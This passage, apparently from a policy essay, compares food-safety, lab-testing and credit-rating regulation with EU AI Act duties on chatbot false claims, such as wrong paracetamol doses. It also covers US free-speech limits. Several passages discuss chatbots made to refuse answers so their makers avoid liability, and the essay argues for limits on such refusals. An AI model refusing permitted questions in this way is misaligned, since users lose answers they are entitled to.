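But people who ask about doses care only about the 3%, so the law should also hold the firm responsible for its choice of model. This seems fairer for chatbots than it was for ground beef, because Supreme Beef couldn't clean its trimmings, while a chatbot firm can add checks, switch suppliers or have the chatbot decline the questions it gets wrong. The court decided that case on the wording of one statute, so a new law could avoid the problem by stating that the duty covers faults in models a firm buys from others.

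### Less contamination, as much illness

FSIS kept testing for *Salmonella* after it lost the case. Its *2021-2023 National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria For Foods (NACMCF)* acknowledges that FSIS found much less *Salmonella* in raw poultry after it introduced the limits, but that illness from poultry had not decreased.

One likely reason is that the service measured the wrong thing. Its test shows only whether a sample contains any *Salmonella*, not how much it contains or how likely that type is to cause serious illness. A plant can therefore cut its share of positive samples without improving the worst ones. The stage of production at which samples are taken also matters. At a public meeting in January 2026, a scientist from Consumer Reports cited the service's results for 2022, which found *Salmonella* in 4.14% of chicken carcasses, 7.62% of chicken parts and 24.2% of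 ground chicken. A regulator that tested only carcasses would miss the higher rates in parts and ground chicken.

A false-claim rate could mislead in the same way. A general assistant might halve its rate by getting more dates and place names right while still approving double doses. Testing the developer's model before a deploying firm adds its leaflets and instructions would be like testing only the carcass.

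In August 2024 the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) proposed treating raw chicken and ground turkey as adulterated if they contained certain levels and types of *Salmonella*. FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025) explains that the service also considered a limit for flocks arriving for slaughter, but rejected it because research didn't support any particular threshold and small producers said the burden would overwhelm them. The proposal drew 7,089 comments, many of them questioning the service's legal authority, and FSIS withdrew it in April 2025.

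In December it also indefinitely delayed checks on breaded, stuffed chicken, citing problems with the available tests. *Support for USDA-FSIS’ Withdrawn Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the Consumer Reports scientist disputed this because the service itself had named a test validated at the required level. At that meeting, the service was still looking for ways to make lower contamination lead to less illness.

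The service's latest step again relies on plants. The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, announced in June, in which plants can measure *Salmonella* levels at points along the production line or add validated control points to their plans. Measuring along the line would produce the before-and-after figures that were missing in the Supreme Beef case. In return, plants may ask to take fewer of the routine samples that the rules require. This could be a good exchange if plants measure honestly and the service sees the results, but it could also leave outsiders with less evidence about what the plants sell.

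### Testing laboratories with known samples

Medical laboratories resemble AI developers more closely than chicken plants do, because their product is a statement of fact, such as "your blood glucose is 95". A wrong one can hurt somebody who has no way of checking it. Under a 1988 US law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, laboratories must have written procedures, quality controls and qualified staff. For many common tests they must also pass proficiency testing, which works like this:

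1. An approved outside programme sends the laboratory samples whose values the staff don't know, usually five at a time, three times a year.
2. The staff test them in the same way as patients' samples. They may not send them to another laboratory or compare answers before the deadline.
3. The programme compares each answer with a target. For glucose, the answer must generally fall within 8% of it.
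4. For most tests the laboratory needs four right answers out of five. For blood groups it needs all five, since the wrong blood can kill a patient.
5. A laboratory that fails twice in a row, or in two rounds out of three, may have to stop offering that test.

With only five samples in a round, a laboratory that gets 10% of its results wrong would still pass about 92% of the time. One that gets 30% wrong would pass about 53% of the time, but it would probably fail two rounds before long. The scheme works because the rounds are repeated. An AI regulator could similarly send a few new questions to a live chatbot every month instead of relying on one large test before release.

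The target is often the average of what many laboratories reported, sometimes only those using the same equipment. No official decides how much glucose the sample contains, which is relevant to anyone who worries about officials deciding what is true. But a whole group of laboratories can share an error, and then the average is wrong too. This problem would be much worse if AI models were graded against one another, since they learn from much of the same text.

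Laboratories can also treat proficiency samples differently from patients' samples. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that the blood-testing company Theranos had run some of its proficiency samples on both its own devices and conventional machines, and got different results. Former employees said it then reported the results from the conventional machines. The company denied breaking the rules. A chatbot firm could similarly answer the regulator's questions with a more expensive model than the public gets, so the regulator should send its questions through the public app without identifying them as a test.

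It is hard to say how much proficiency testing has improved patients' results, because the law covered laboratories all over the country within a few years and left little to compare them with. But the scheme does provide regular outside evidence about whether a laboratory's answers are right, which a HACCP plan alone doesn't.

### Good records of a weak experiment

Good laboratory practice (GLP) covers claims such as whether a chemical is safe enough to sell. The FDA introduced it in 1978 after investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested drugs and pesticides for manufacturers, had invented results. Under GLP, every study needs a written protocol, a director responsible for the study, a separate quality unit and an archive of the raw data. An inspector can then reconstruct what happened to each test animal, which makes fraud considerably harder.

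A laboratory can follow every rule of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), keep perfect records and still run an experiment that can't detect the effect it is looking for. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues made this criticism in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009), which discussed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. American and European regulators had relied heavily on a small number of industry-funded GLP studies that found it safe at low doses, and had given little weight to many academic studies that found harm. Myers and colleagues argued that the GLP studies used insensitive animals and outdated methods.

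Some of these critics had produced the academic studies themselves, so they weren't neutral, and GLP's defenders can fairly reply that poor records make good science hard to check. But the distinction between good records and good science matters for AI. An inspector could confirm that a firm ran its dose test on the stated date, with the stated model, and kept all the answers, but these checks wouldn't reveal that the test had no questions about children. A record-keeping rule needs a second reviewer who knows the subject and can judge whether the test could have found important errors.

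### Rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to default. The US and the EU both regulate the agencies that issue ratings, and both forbid officials to dictate what the ratings should be. Under the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may not regulate "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them. Article 23 of the EU's 2009 regulation on rating agencies likewise bars public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or the methods used to produce them.

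Regulators of credit rating agencies can control only part of the process that produces ratings. In the US, they can require an agency to manage conflicts of interest, publish its methods, keep records and follow its own procedures. The EU also requires methods to be rigorous, systematic and tested against past results, but leaves the choice of method to the agency. Both require agencies to publish how often borrowers with each rating later defaulted.

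Requiring rating agencies to publish their track records addresses the problem of who decides what is true, because defaults are public and anyone can check whether top-rated bonds were as safe as the agency suggested. But the evidence may come too late. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006. A chatbot's answers about drug doses can be checked against a label the same day, but for a forecast or a disputed claim in economics, a published track record may be the best check available.

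After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue a credit rating agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts its own method relied on. Like American libel law, this provision combines a rule about outputs with a test of the process that produced them.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no evidence that they had become more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings (poor ratings for borrowers that didn't default soon afterwards). Their downgrades also became less informative, since bond and share prices reacted less to them. These changes were stronger in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced less competition from Fitch and had more reputation to protect.

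The likely explanation is that an agency gets sued for rating a bond too high and almost never for rating it too low, so an agency that can't easily improve its judgement can still protect itself by giving lower ratings. However, the before-and-after comparison spans a financial crisis, which would make any agency more cautious. The researchers tested for effects of the business cycle and still found the change, but no such test can rule those effects out entirely.

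The Act removed a protection that had let companies quote credit ratings in their offering documents without exposing the rating agency to certain lawsuits. Some agencies responded by refusing permission to quote their ratings. Issuers of some asset-backed bonds had to include ratings by law, so they couldn't sell new bonds until the SEC waived the requirement, which it did the day after the Act became law. AI developers could likewise avoid liability by making their models refuse to answer, so any new liability for false claims probably needs a limit on unnecessary refusals, as a release test does.

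### A "superior" peanut plant

In 2008 and 2009, peanut products from the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) infected more than 700 people with *Salmonella* and may have killed nine. In March 2008, a few months before the outbreak, an auditor from AIB International had rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia "superior". PCA had arranged and paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. The New York Times later reported that the auditor didn't know peanuts could easily carry *Salmonella*. PCA's own tests had found the bacteria several times, but it had shipped the products anyway.

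Large food companies bought from PCA partly because of such audits. Nestlé sent its own inspectors instead, and they rejected two of PCA's plants. The inspectors worked for the company that would suffer if the peanuts were bad, whereas AIB's customer was PCA, which wanted a good grade. In 2015 a judge sentenced PCA's former head, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison for the fraud, but that doesn't show that the audit could have prevented it.

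Government oversight can also fail. *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* describes a 2007 outbreak in which Canadian beef infected more than 100 Americans with *E. coli*. American investigators found that many Canadian plants weren't complying with HACCP, and that the Canadian regulator hadn't followed up properly when tests detected contamination.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, suggests that changing who pays the auditor can help a great deal. The experiment covered factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when 59% actually did. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from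 a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories polluted less. This evidence is unusually good because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system. An AI law that requires outside audits could copy the whole system, including the repeat measurements.

### What the better results have in common

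Process rules worked best where someone already knew how to remove the hazard. Milk and juice producers could use heat, whose effects researchers had measured, but oyster producers had only a plan. The dose chatbot's calculator is less dependable than heat, so a regulator should expect a smaller improvement from a hazard plan for chatbots than from one for juice, and should insist on evidence that each control works.

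In the better schemes, someone outside the firm checked the product. Government laboratories tested ground beef for *E. coli*, and proficiency programmes send samples to medical laboratories. Customers of the Peanut Corporation of America instead relied on a certificate, and regulators who trusted Good Laboratory Practice could end up with well-kept records of an insensitive test. The outside check has to measure something closely tied to the harm. Otherwise firms will improve their results while people get hurt as often as before, as seems to have happened with chicken.

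Finally, failure had consequences that the firm could avoid only by fixing the fault. A beef plant couldn't sell a contaminated batch, and a laboratory that kept failing could lose the right to run the test. But Supreme Beef escaped these consequences because the law didn't clearly cover the meat it bought, and the rating agencies found it easier to be cautious than accurate. For a dose chatbot, the equivalent would be losing permission to answer questions about a medicine after repeatedly failing an outside test on it. Wrongful refusals would count as failures, and so would errors that came with the licensed model.

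## The EU AI Act's quality-management duty

The EU's AI Act comes closest, among laws already passed, to applying the method of the juice and meat rules to AI. Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and records for meeting set requirements. As with HACCP, the firm writes its own plan and must follow it. Unlike the juice rule, the Act sets no figure that the plan must achieve. Article 17 will apply to the dose chatbot only if it counts as a medical device, and not before August 2028.

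### What the provider must keep

The European Commission's *Article 17*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists 13 elements, lettered (a) to (m), which the table sorts into eight groups. The right-hand column gives only examples, because the Act mostly leaves the form of the evidence to the provider.

| Group | What Article 17 requires | Evidence for the dose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Design (a–c) | A compliance strategy, procedures for managing changes, and methods for design, development and quality control | A written rule that no approved dose may exceed the label, who signed it off, and a record of every model update |
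| Testing (d, e) | Tests before, during and after development, how often they happen, and the technical standards used | The questions, the pass mark, the model version and every answer |
| Data (f) | Procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering and storing data | Where the leaflets came from and what the firm did to them |
| Risk (g) | The risk management system under Article 9 | A list of hazards, a control for each, and the reason for accepting the remaining risk |
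| Monitoring (h) | A system for monitoring the product after release | Monthly samples of answers, complaints, and the error rate that triggers a correction |
| Incidents (i) | Procedures for reporting serious incidents | Who decides whether to report, and what caused each incident |
| Records (j, k) | Record-keeping, and procedures for dealing with authorities and customers | Dated versions of each document, and correspondence with regulators |
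| Accountability (l, m) | Resources, security of supply, and the responsibilities of managers and staff | The name of the person who can stop a release, and a plan in case the supplier withdraws the model |

The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes more detailed requirements in a draft of the supporting standard. Under that draft, a test plan needed acceptance criteria, reproducible conditions, and written results. The provider had to assess its suppliers and keep reassessing them, and had to validate the system again even after changes too small to count as a "substantial modification" under the Act. A firm that moved its dose chatbot to a larger model would therefore have had to retest it.

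Article 17 lets small firms do less by requiring effort in proportion to the provider's size, and the July 2026 amendment extended this wording to companies somewhat larger than small businesses. All of these firms must still be as rigorous as their product needs to comply. This matters for software because a start-up with five employees can give as many people the wrong dose as a large company can.

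### Who sets the pass mark

Two other articles bear directly on how often a system is wrong. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to estimate them, including under foreseeable misuse. After release, the provider must add any risks its monitoring finds. It must remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give the firms that use the system the information they need. A provider therefore can't rely on a warning about a fault it could feasibly have fixed.

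Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Defining the threshold in advance keeps a firm from lowering it after a bad result. But the provider chooses the threshold, which only has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", and the article doesn't specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and someone outside the firm may review its decision later.

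Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life. The provider must declare that level and the metric used in the instructions for use. The European Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article doesn't set a minimum level or tell the Commission to set one. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find legal shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity requirements.

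The declaration is probably the most useful part of Article 15 for controlling false claims. If a firm declares that its chatbot gets 98% of doses right and the true figure is 90%, an authority can test the claim and prove it false. However, the declaration is in the instructions that go to the pharmacy chain, and the chain's customers may never see it. The provider also picks the metric, so a firm could declare only overall accuracy and leave out the most important figure, the share of forbidden doses its chatbot approves.

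Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, shows how the duty might work in practice. One yes-or-no item is whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are on record. A firm whose chatbot gets one dose in ten wrong could truthfully answer yes, as long as it had recorded that error rate along with the system's accuracy and limits.

### The same wrong dose from two chatbots

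An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam grading or credit scoring. Or it may be, or be a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside check before sale, as many medical devices do.

EU law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device that needs outside approval. If a firm sold the dose chatbot as a tool that tells patients how much medicine to take, the chatbot would therefore probably be high-risk, and its provider would have to do everything listed in the table.

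Suppose the man who ended up in hospital had asked a general assistant instead and received the same answer, 4,000 mg a day. Its developer never offered it as a guide to treatment, so it is probably not high-risk, in which case Articles 9, 15 and 17 don't apply. The developer must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but that wouldn't correct the dose.

The two cases differ in the product's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives firms a reason to describe a product as general information. A disclaimer probably wouldn't exempt a firm from the duty if its advertisements invite people to ask about their medicines, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't need to advertise this, because people ask about medicines anyway. Since the assistant is likely to have far more users, the duty may well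 not cover the product that gives out more wrong doses.

The Annex III route covers some false claims outside medicine. For example, software that summarizes job applications might state that an applicant lacks a licence she holds, and that one false sentence could lead to her rejection. Because Annex III lists recruitment, the provider would have to meet the full set of duties.

A firm that builds on someone else's AI also needs to know where that AI goes wrong. The July 2026 amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), strengthened the rules on sharing this information. A firm that turns another company's general system into a high-risk one becomes the provider. The original provider must tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn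 its system into a high-risk one.

A company that supplies a general-purpose model as a component must separately agree in writing with the high-risk provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The dose firm would be responsible for the finished chatbot, but it would also have a legal basis for demanding to know about the model's faults before using it. That would put it in a better position than Supreme Beef, which blamed its suppliers for contaminated meat.

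### The delay

Providers originally had to comply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for regulated products. The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission had requested them in 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

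Chatbots already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Firms often replace the underlying model, so the exemption may not last long for many AI products, though there will probably be some disagreement about which replacements are significant.

A medical chatbot's duties could also be reduced before they take effect. The amendment lets the Commission limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which products and which duties. Limiting these duties would avoid duplicate paperwork about the same hazard. But medical-device law predates chatbots that can answer any question, so the Commission would need to check that the law covers errors such as an invented dose before removing the AI Act's corresponding duties.

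### Who checks

Article 43 of the Act, as reproduced by Springlex, applies a procedure based on internal control to every Annex III category except biometrics. The provider examines its own quality system and technical documents, then declares that it complies. The software that misdescribed the job applicant could therefore reach the market without anyone outside the company seeing its test results.

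Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are subject to a stricter rule. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers that haven't fully applied the relevant harmonised standard need an outside assessment from a "notified body". This is an organisation, often a private company, that a national government has approved to assess products.

The medical dose chatbot would also go to a notified body, because regulated products follow the procedure in their own safety law. The July 2026 amendment specifies that the assessment must cover the Article 17 quality system too. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes how an outside body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, and then monitors the quality system. If the body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own adequate tests. This testing is the scheme's best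 protection against wrong doses, since a competent reviewer could ask the chatbot a few hundred dose questions and refuse a certificate if it answered wrongly.

The weakness is that the provider chooses and pays the notified body. The Peanut Corporation of America had a similar arrangement with the auditor that rated its plant "superior". Unlike that auditor, notified bodies need government approval and can lose it. But the Act doesn't assign them at random or pay them from a central fund, both of which the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

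After release, the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except for regulated products. National authorities would therefore supervise a chatbot for medical doses even if OpenAI had built it on its own model. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, to which few duties about accuracy apply.

### A standard that defines quality as compliance

Providers can meet Article 17 by following a European standard, EN 18286:2026. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations made up of national standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first standard supporting the AI Act. According to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, the two organisations adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable on October 14, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal.

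The Journal reference gives the standard legal force by creating a presumption of conformity, under which the law assumes that a firm following the standard meets the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The presumption is rebuttable and covers only quality management. An authority could still argue under Article 15 that a dose chatbot isn't accurate enough, even if the firm fully follows EN 18286.

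CEN-CENELEC's consultation draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has seven main clauses after the definitions. They cover the quality system and its documents, management responsibility, planning, staff and resources, "product realization", operation, and reviews of the system's performance. Product realization includes design, testing and data, while operation includes suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents. An annex shows auditors which part of the Act each clause is meant to satisfy.

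The draft says quality "can be understood as compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the Act places on providers. As CMS points out, ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, focuses on customer satisfaction instead. The change makes sense for a dose chatbot, because a customer can be happy with a confident wrong answer. But for accuracy, the definition is circular. A quality product complies, a product complies if its accuracy is appropriate, and the provider initially decides what is appropriate.

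Some firms already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage their AI, but these don't create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission's FAQ states that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality system the Act requires, which is why the Commission asked for a new one. CMS explains that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation as a whole, while the draft of EN 18286 focuses on whether each AI system complies, and adds duties such as incident reporting and monitoring after release. A company could have excellent policies under ISO/IEC 42001 without having tested its dose chatbot on children's doses. The draft includes a mapping of its clauses to the older standard, so firms can reuse much of what they have.

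ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed to EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". That seems optimistic with regard to false claims. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, says the standard is meant to complement others, including ones on accuracy. Those others were all still in development in October, according to the Parliament's briefing.

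The accuracy standard might specify how providers must measure errors, and could conceivably set limits for particular uses. Its drafters may therefore have more influence over false claims than the legislators who required "appropriate" accuracy. Experts from industry, civil society and universities draft these standards in committee, and outsiders can find it hard to follow their work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission in November.

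### What developers of general models owe

General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Article 53 gives their developers four duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, including how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
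- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish the summary of training content

Most open-source models are exempt from the first two. The second would help the dose firm most, but the Act doesn't list a false-claim rate among the things developers must hand over, which include permitted uses, input formats and licences.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

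Wrong doses fit the definition of systemic risk poorly, because the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weaker models also make ordinary factual errors, and usually make more of them. The definition does cover significant effects on public health that can spread at scale, and an assistant that gives a million people the wrong limit for Tylenol Extra Strength could have such effects.

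The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Those who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the traits that could lead to one. A developer must therefore consider whether made-up claims could contribute to a disaster, but it has no duty to make them rarer in everyday answers.

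The Code's rules on responsibility have the same limit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, the counterpart of Article 17's accountability element. Signatories must allocate four responsibilities: oversight of risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These duties cover only systemic risk, so a company could comply fully with Commitment 8 without making anyone responsible for wrong doses.

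The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also evaluate a model itself, but only to investigate systemic risks or when documents aren't enough to establish compliance. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer whose assistant gets one dose in 20 wrong doesn't breach Article 53 if its documentation is in order.

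Developers who sign the Code don't get a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can give. The Parliament's briefing reports that the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### Compliant and often wrong

The best argument for leaving numerical limits out of Article 17 is that it covers such a wide range of products. An error limit strict enough for systems that set medicine doses might keep every exam-grading system off the market, and a limit loose enough for exam grading would permit many overdoses. Coglianese and Crum make much the same argument for management-based rules in general.

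Making the firm write down its own threshold also helps, because many firms would choose a stricter threshold to avoid having to defend a lax one. A provider that proposes to get one dose in 20 wrong has to justify that figure to a notified body and risks having a judge read it after somebody is hurt.

Suppose a firm sets its limit for wrong doses at 5%. It tests the chatbot on 2,000 typical questions and finds 80 wrong doses, a rate of 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.2% to just under 5%, so the chatbot passes even if the whole interval has to be below the limit. The firm judges the remaining risk acceptable because the chatbot advises people to check the label. It declares 96% accuracy, monitors complaints and keeps every record. If 100,000 people a day ask about a dose, about 4,000 of them would get a wrong one each day.

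A competitor sets its error limit at 0.5% and measures 0.6%, so it must improve the chatbot or explain why it is relaxing the limit. Only the competitor has a compliance problem, even though its chatbot makes fewer than a sixth as many errors as the first firm's. This gives providers an incentive to set easy targets.

A notified body would probably reject 4% for paracetamol, because an overdose can kill. The reviewer would then supply the missing number, one product at a time and mostly out of public view, and two reviewers might choose different numbers. For the self-assessed uses in Annex III, nobody outside the firm has to consider the number before release.

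Under Article 82 of the Act, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system meets every requirement but still presents a risk to people's health or safety, the authority must require the firm to address the risk. This valuable backstop works more like an output rule, since the authority can step in because of what the system does to people. But the authority has to discover the problem first, and it may see no reason in the firm's records to investigate.

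Nobody can tell whether Article 17 reduces false claims, because no provider has had to comply with it yet. Food regulation suggests that it will help more where an outsider tests the answers than where firms assess themselves. An outsider would test the dose chatbot's answers. The chatbot is also the sort of narrow product for which Coglianese and Crum accept a performance standard, so the standards bodies could set a maximum rate of wrong doses for medical chatbots without affecting exam graders or recruitment software.

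Measuring any reduction in errors will be difficult even after 2028. Articles 9 and 15 will make providers produce error figures, which is more than most of them publish now. But one firm may count wrong answers, another wrong approvals, and a third only errors on questions its chatbot agreed to answer. Unless the accuracy standard sets a common measure for each kind of product, a regulator won't be able to compare two chatbots that give dosing advice, or tell whether such products are improving.

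The duty keeps officials out of most disputes about what is true, largely because it does not cover the products that raise them. If lawmakers extended Articles 15 and 17 to general assistants, each provider would need an answer key before it could declare an accuracy level, and an authority could then reject the provider's answers to disputed questions.

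## Free-expression limits on process rules

A process rule is meant to let a government reduce false claims without ruling on which claims are true, but in the US it can still be unconstitutional. The First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, can limit a rule that changes what a model tells people, as a cap on wrong doses would. It can also limit a rule that makes a company write something, such as a hazard plan, because American courts count this as compelled speech. Since 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has found reporting requirements in four of the state's laws likely to be unconstitutional.

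### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with free-speech rights is speaking. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer did not intend any particular answer, such as advice to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol, and built the system to produce almost any statement, including many that no employee has thought of or believes. The user only asked a question. Salib accepts that AI output deserves some weaker protection because people use it to learn and to write, but thinks sensible safety laws would survive it.

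Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, conclude that the First Amendment generally protects AI output. They don't claim that models have rights. They argue instead that companies shape the answers, and that users have a right to receive them and to use them in their own speech. The Supreme Court relied on a right to receive speech in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The decision rested on the rights of the American addressees, so the foreign publishers didn't need rights of their own.

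The argument from listeners' rights seems the stronger of the two, since it applies even if nobody meant what the chatbot wrote. But it does little for a firm that doesn't want its chatbot tested on drug doses, because someone who asks about paracetamol wants the correct maximum dose. The argument would be much stronger against a rule that led the firm to stop answering, or against officials who blocked answers on a disputed subject.

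Courts have barely begun to consider whether AI output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights. Even if other courts adopt Salib's view, it covers only the model's answers. A developer's staff write its hazard plans and data summaries, so requiring those documents raises a free-speech problem either way.

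### Training as editorial judgment

Developers can also claim protection for the way they build a model. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer does something similar when it leaves certain websites out of its training data, tells human raters which answers to prefer, or writes a system prompt about how to discuss abortion. xAI made this argument in April 2026, when it sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company called developing a model an "expressive act" and objected that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts.

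If courts accept the comparison with editing, process rules for AI will be hard to defend, because a law that made newspapers file hazard plans for inaccurate stories would almost certainly be struck down. But a newspaper editor reads a story before printing it, while nobody at the developer reads the chatbot's answer. Many training decisions also convey no message. For example, a developer whose software deletes the Extra Strength label as a near-duplicate isn't expressing an opinion about paracetamol. Justice Barrett suggested in *Moody* that a company's protection might weaken when it leaves the decisions to an AI system.

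OpenAI suggested in the Walters libel case that ChatGPT's outputs can't count as statements of fact. A developer that describes its model's answers as its own editorial product will find that argument harder to make. Courts could also reasonably protect choices about viewpoint and tone more than the choice of whether to replace an outdated leaflet.

### Three levels of review

Governments can regulate protected speech if they have a good enough reason. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use for laws compelling speech. Two of them, the *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer* tests, are named after Supreme Court cases. *Zauderer* concerned a lawyer's advertisements.

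| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Central Hudson (intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Zauderer | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

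Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and usually survive the Zauderer test, so the parties often dispute which test applies. Companies therefore try to show that a required statement isn't commercial or is controversial.

In its narrowest sense, commercial speech only proposes a transaction, as an advertisement does. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied the term more broadly, to economic information about particular medicines that an Oregon law makes drug companies report.

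The requirement that a notice be "uncontroversial" became harder to satisfy in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the effect has spread to scientific disputes. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from phones carried in pockets, but courts later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and about the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A required notice about a model's errors on vaccines might therefore fail, though one saying that too much paracetamol can damage the liver should pass easily.

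### The reports that courts blocked

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 had much in common with HACCP. Before offering a feature that children were likely to use, a business had to assess eight ways the feature might harm them, such as by exposing them to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". It then had to write a plan, with a timetable, to reduce the risks before any child used the feature.

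In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this duty probably violated the First Amendment because it made businesses give opinions on a controversial subject and act as censors for the state. A business can't reduce children's exposure to harmful material without deciding what is harmful and what to block. The court considered California's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material about them. The business would have to decide whether that material was harmful, although some of it might help.

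California pointed out that the reports were confidential. The court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the compelled speech. It applied strict scrutiny, and the reporting duty failed because the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters or educating parents.

The court didn't reject every risk report, however. It contrasted the Act with a California privacy regulation that requires businesses that hold large amounts of personal data to disclose how many requests they receive to delete or correct it. It also said a duty to measure "certain types of risks" might be acceptable. The court objected to the Act's report because it concerned the risk of children seeing speech the state disfavoured.

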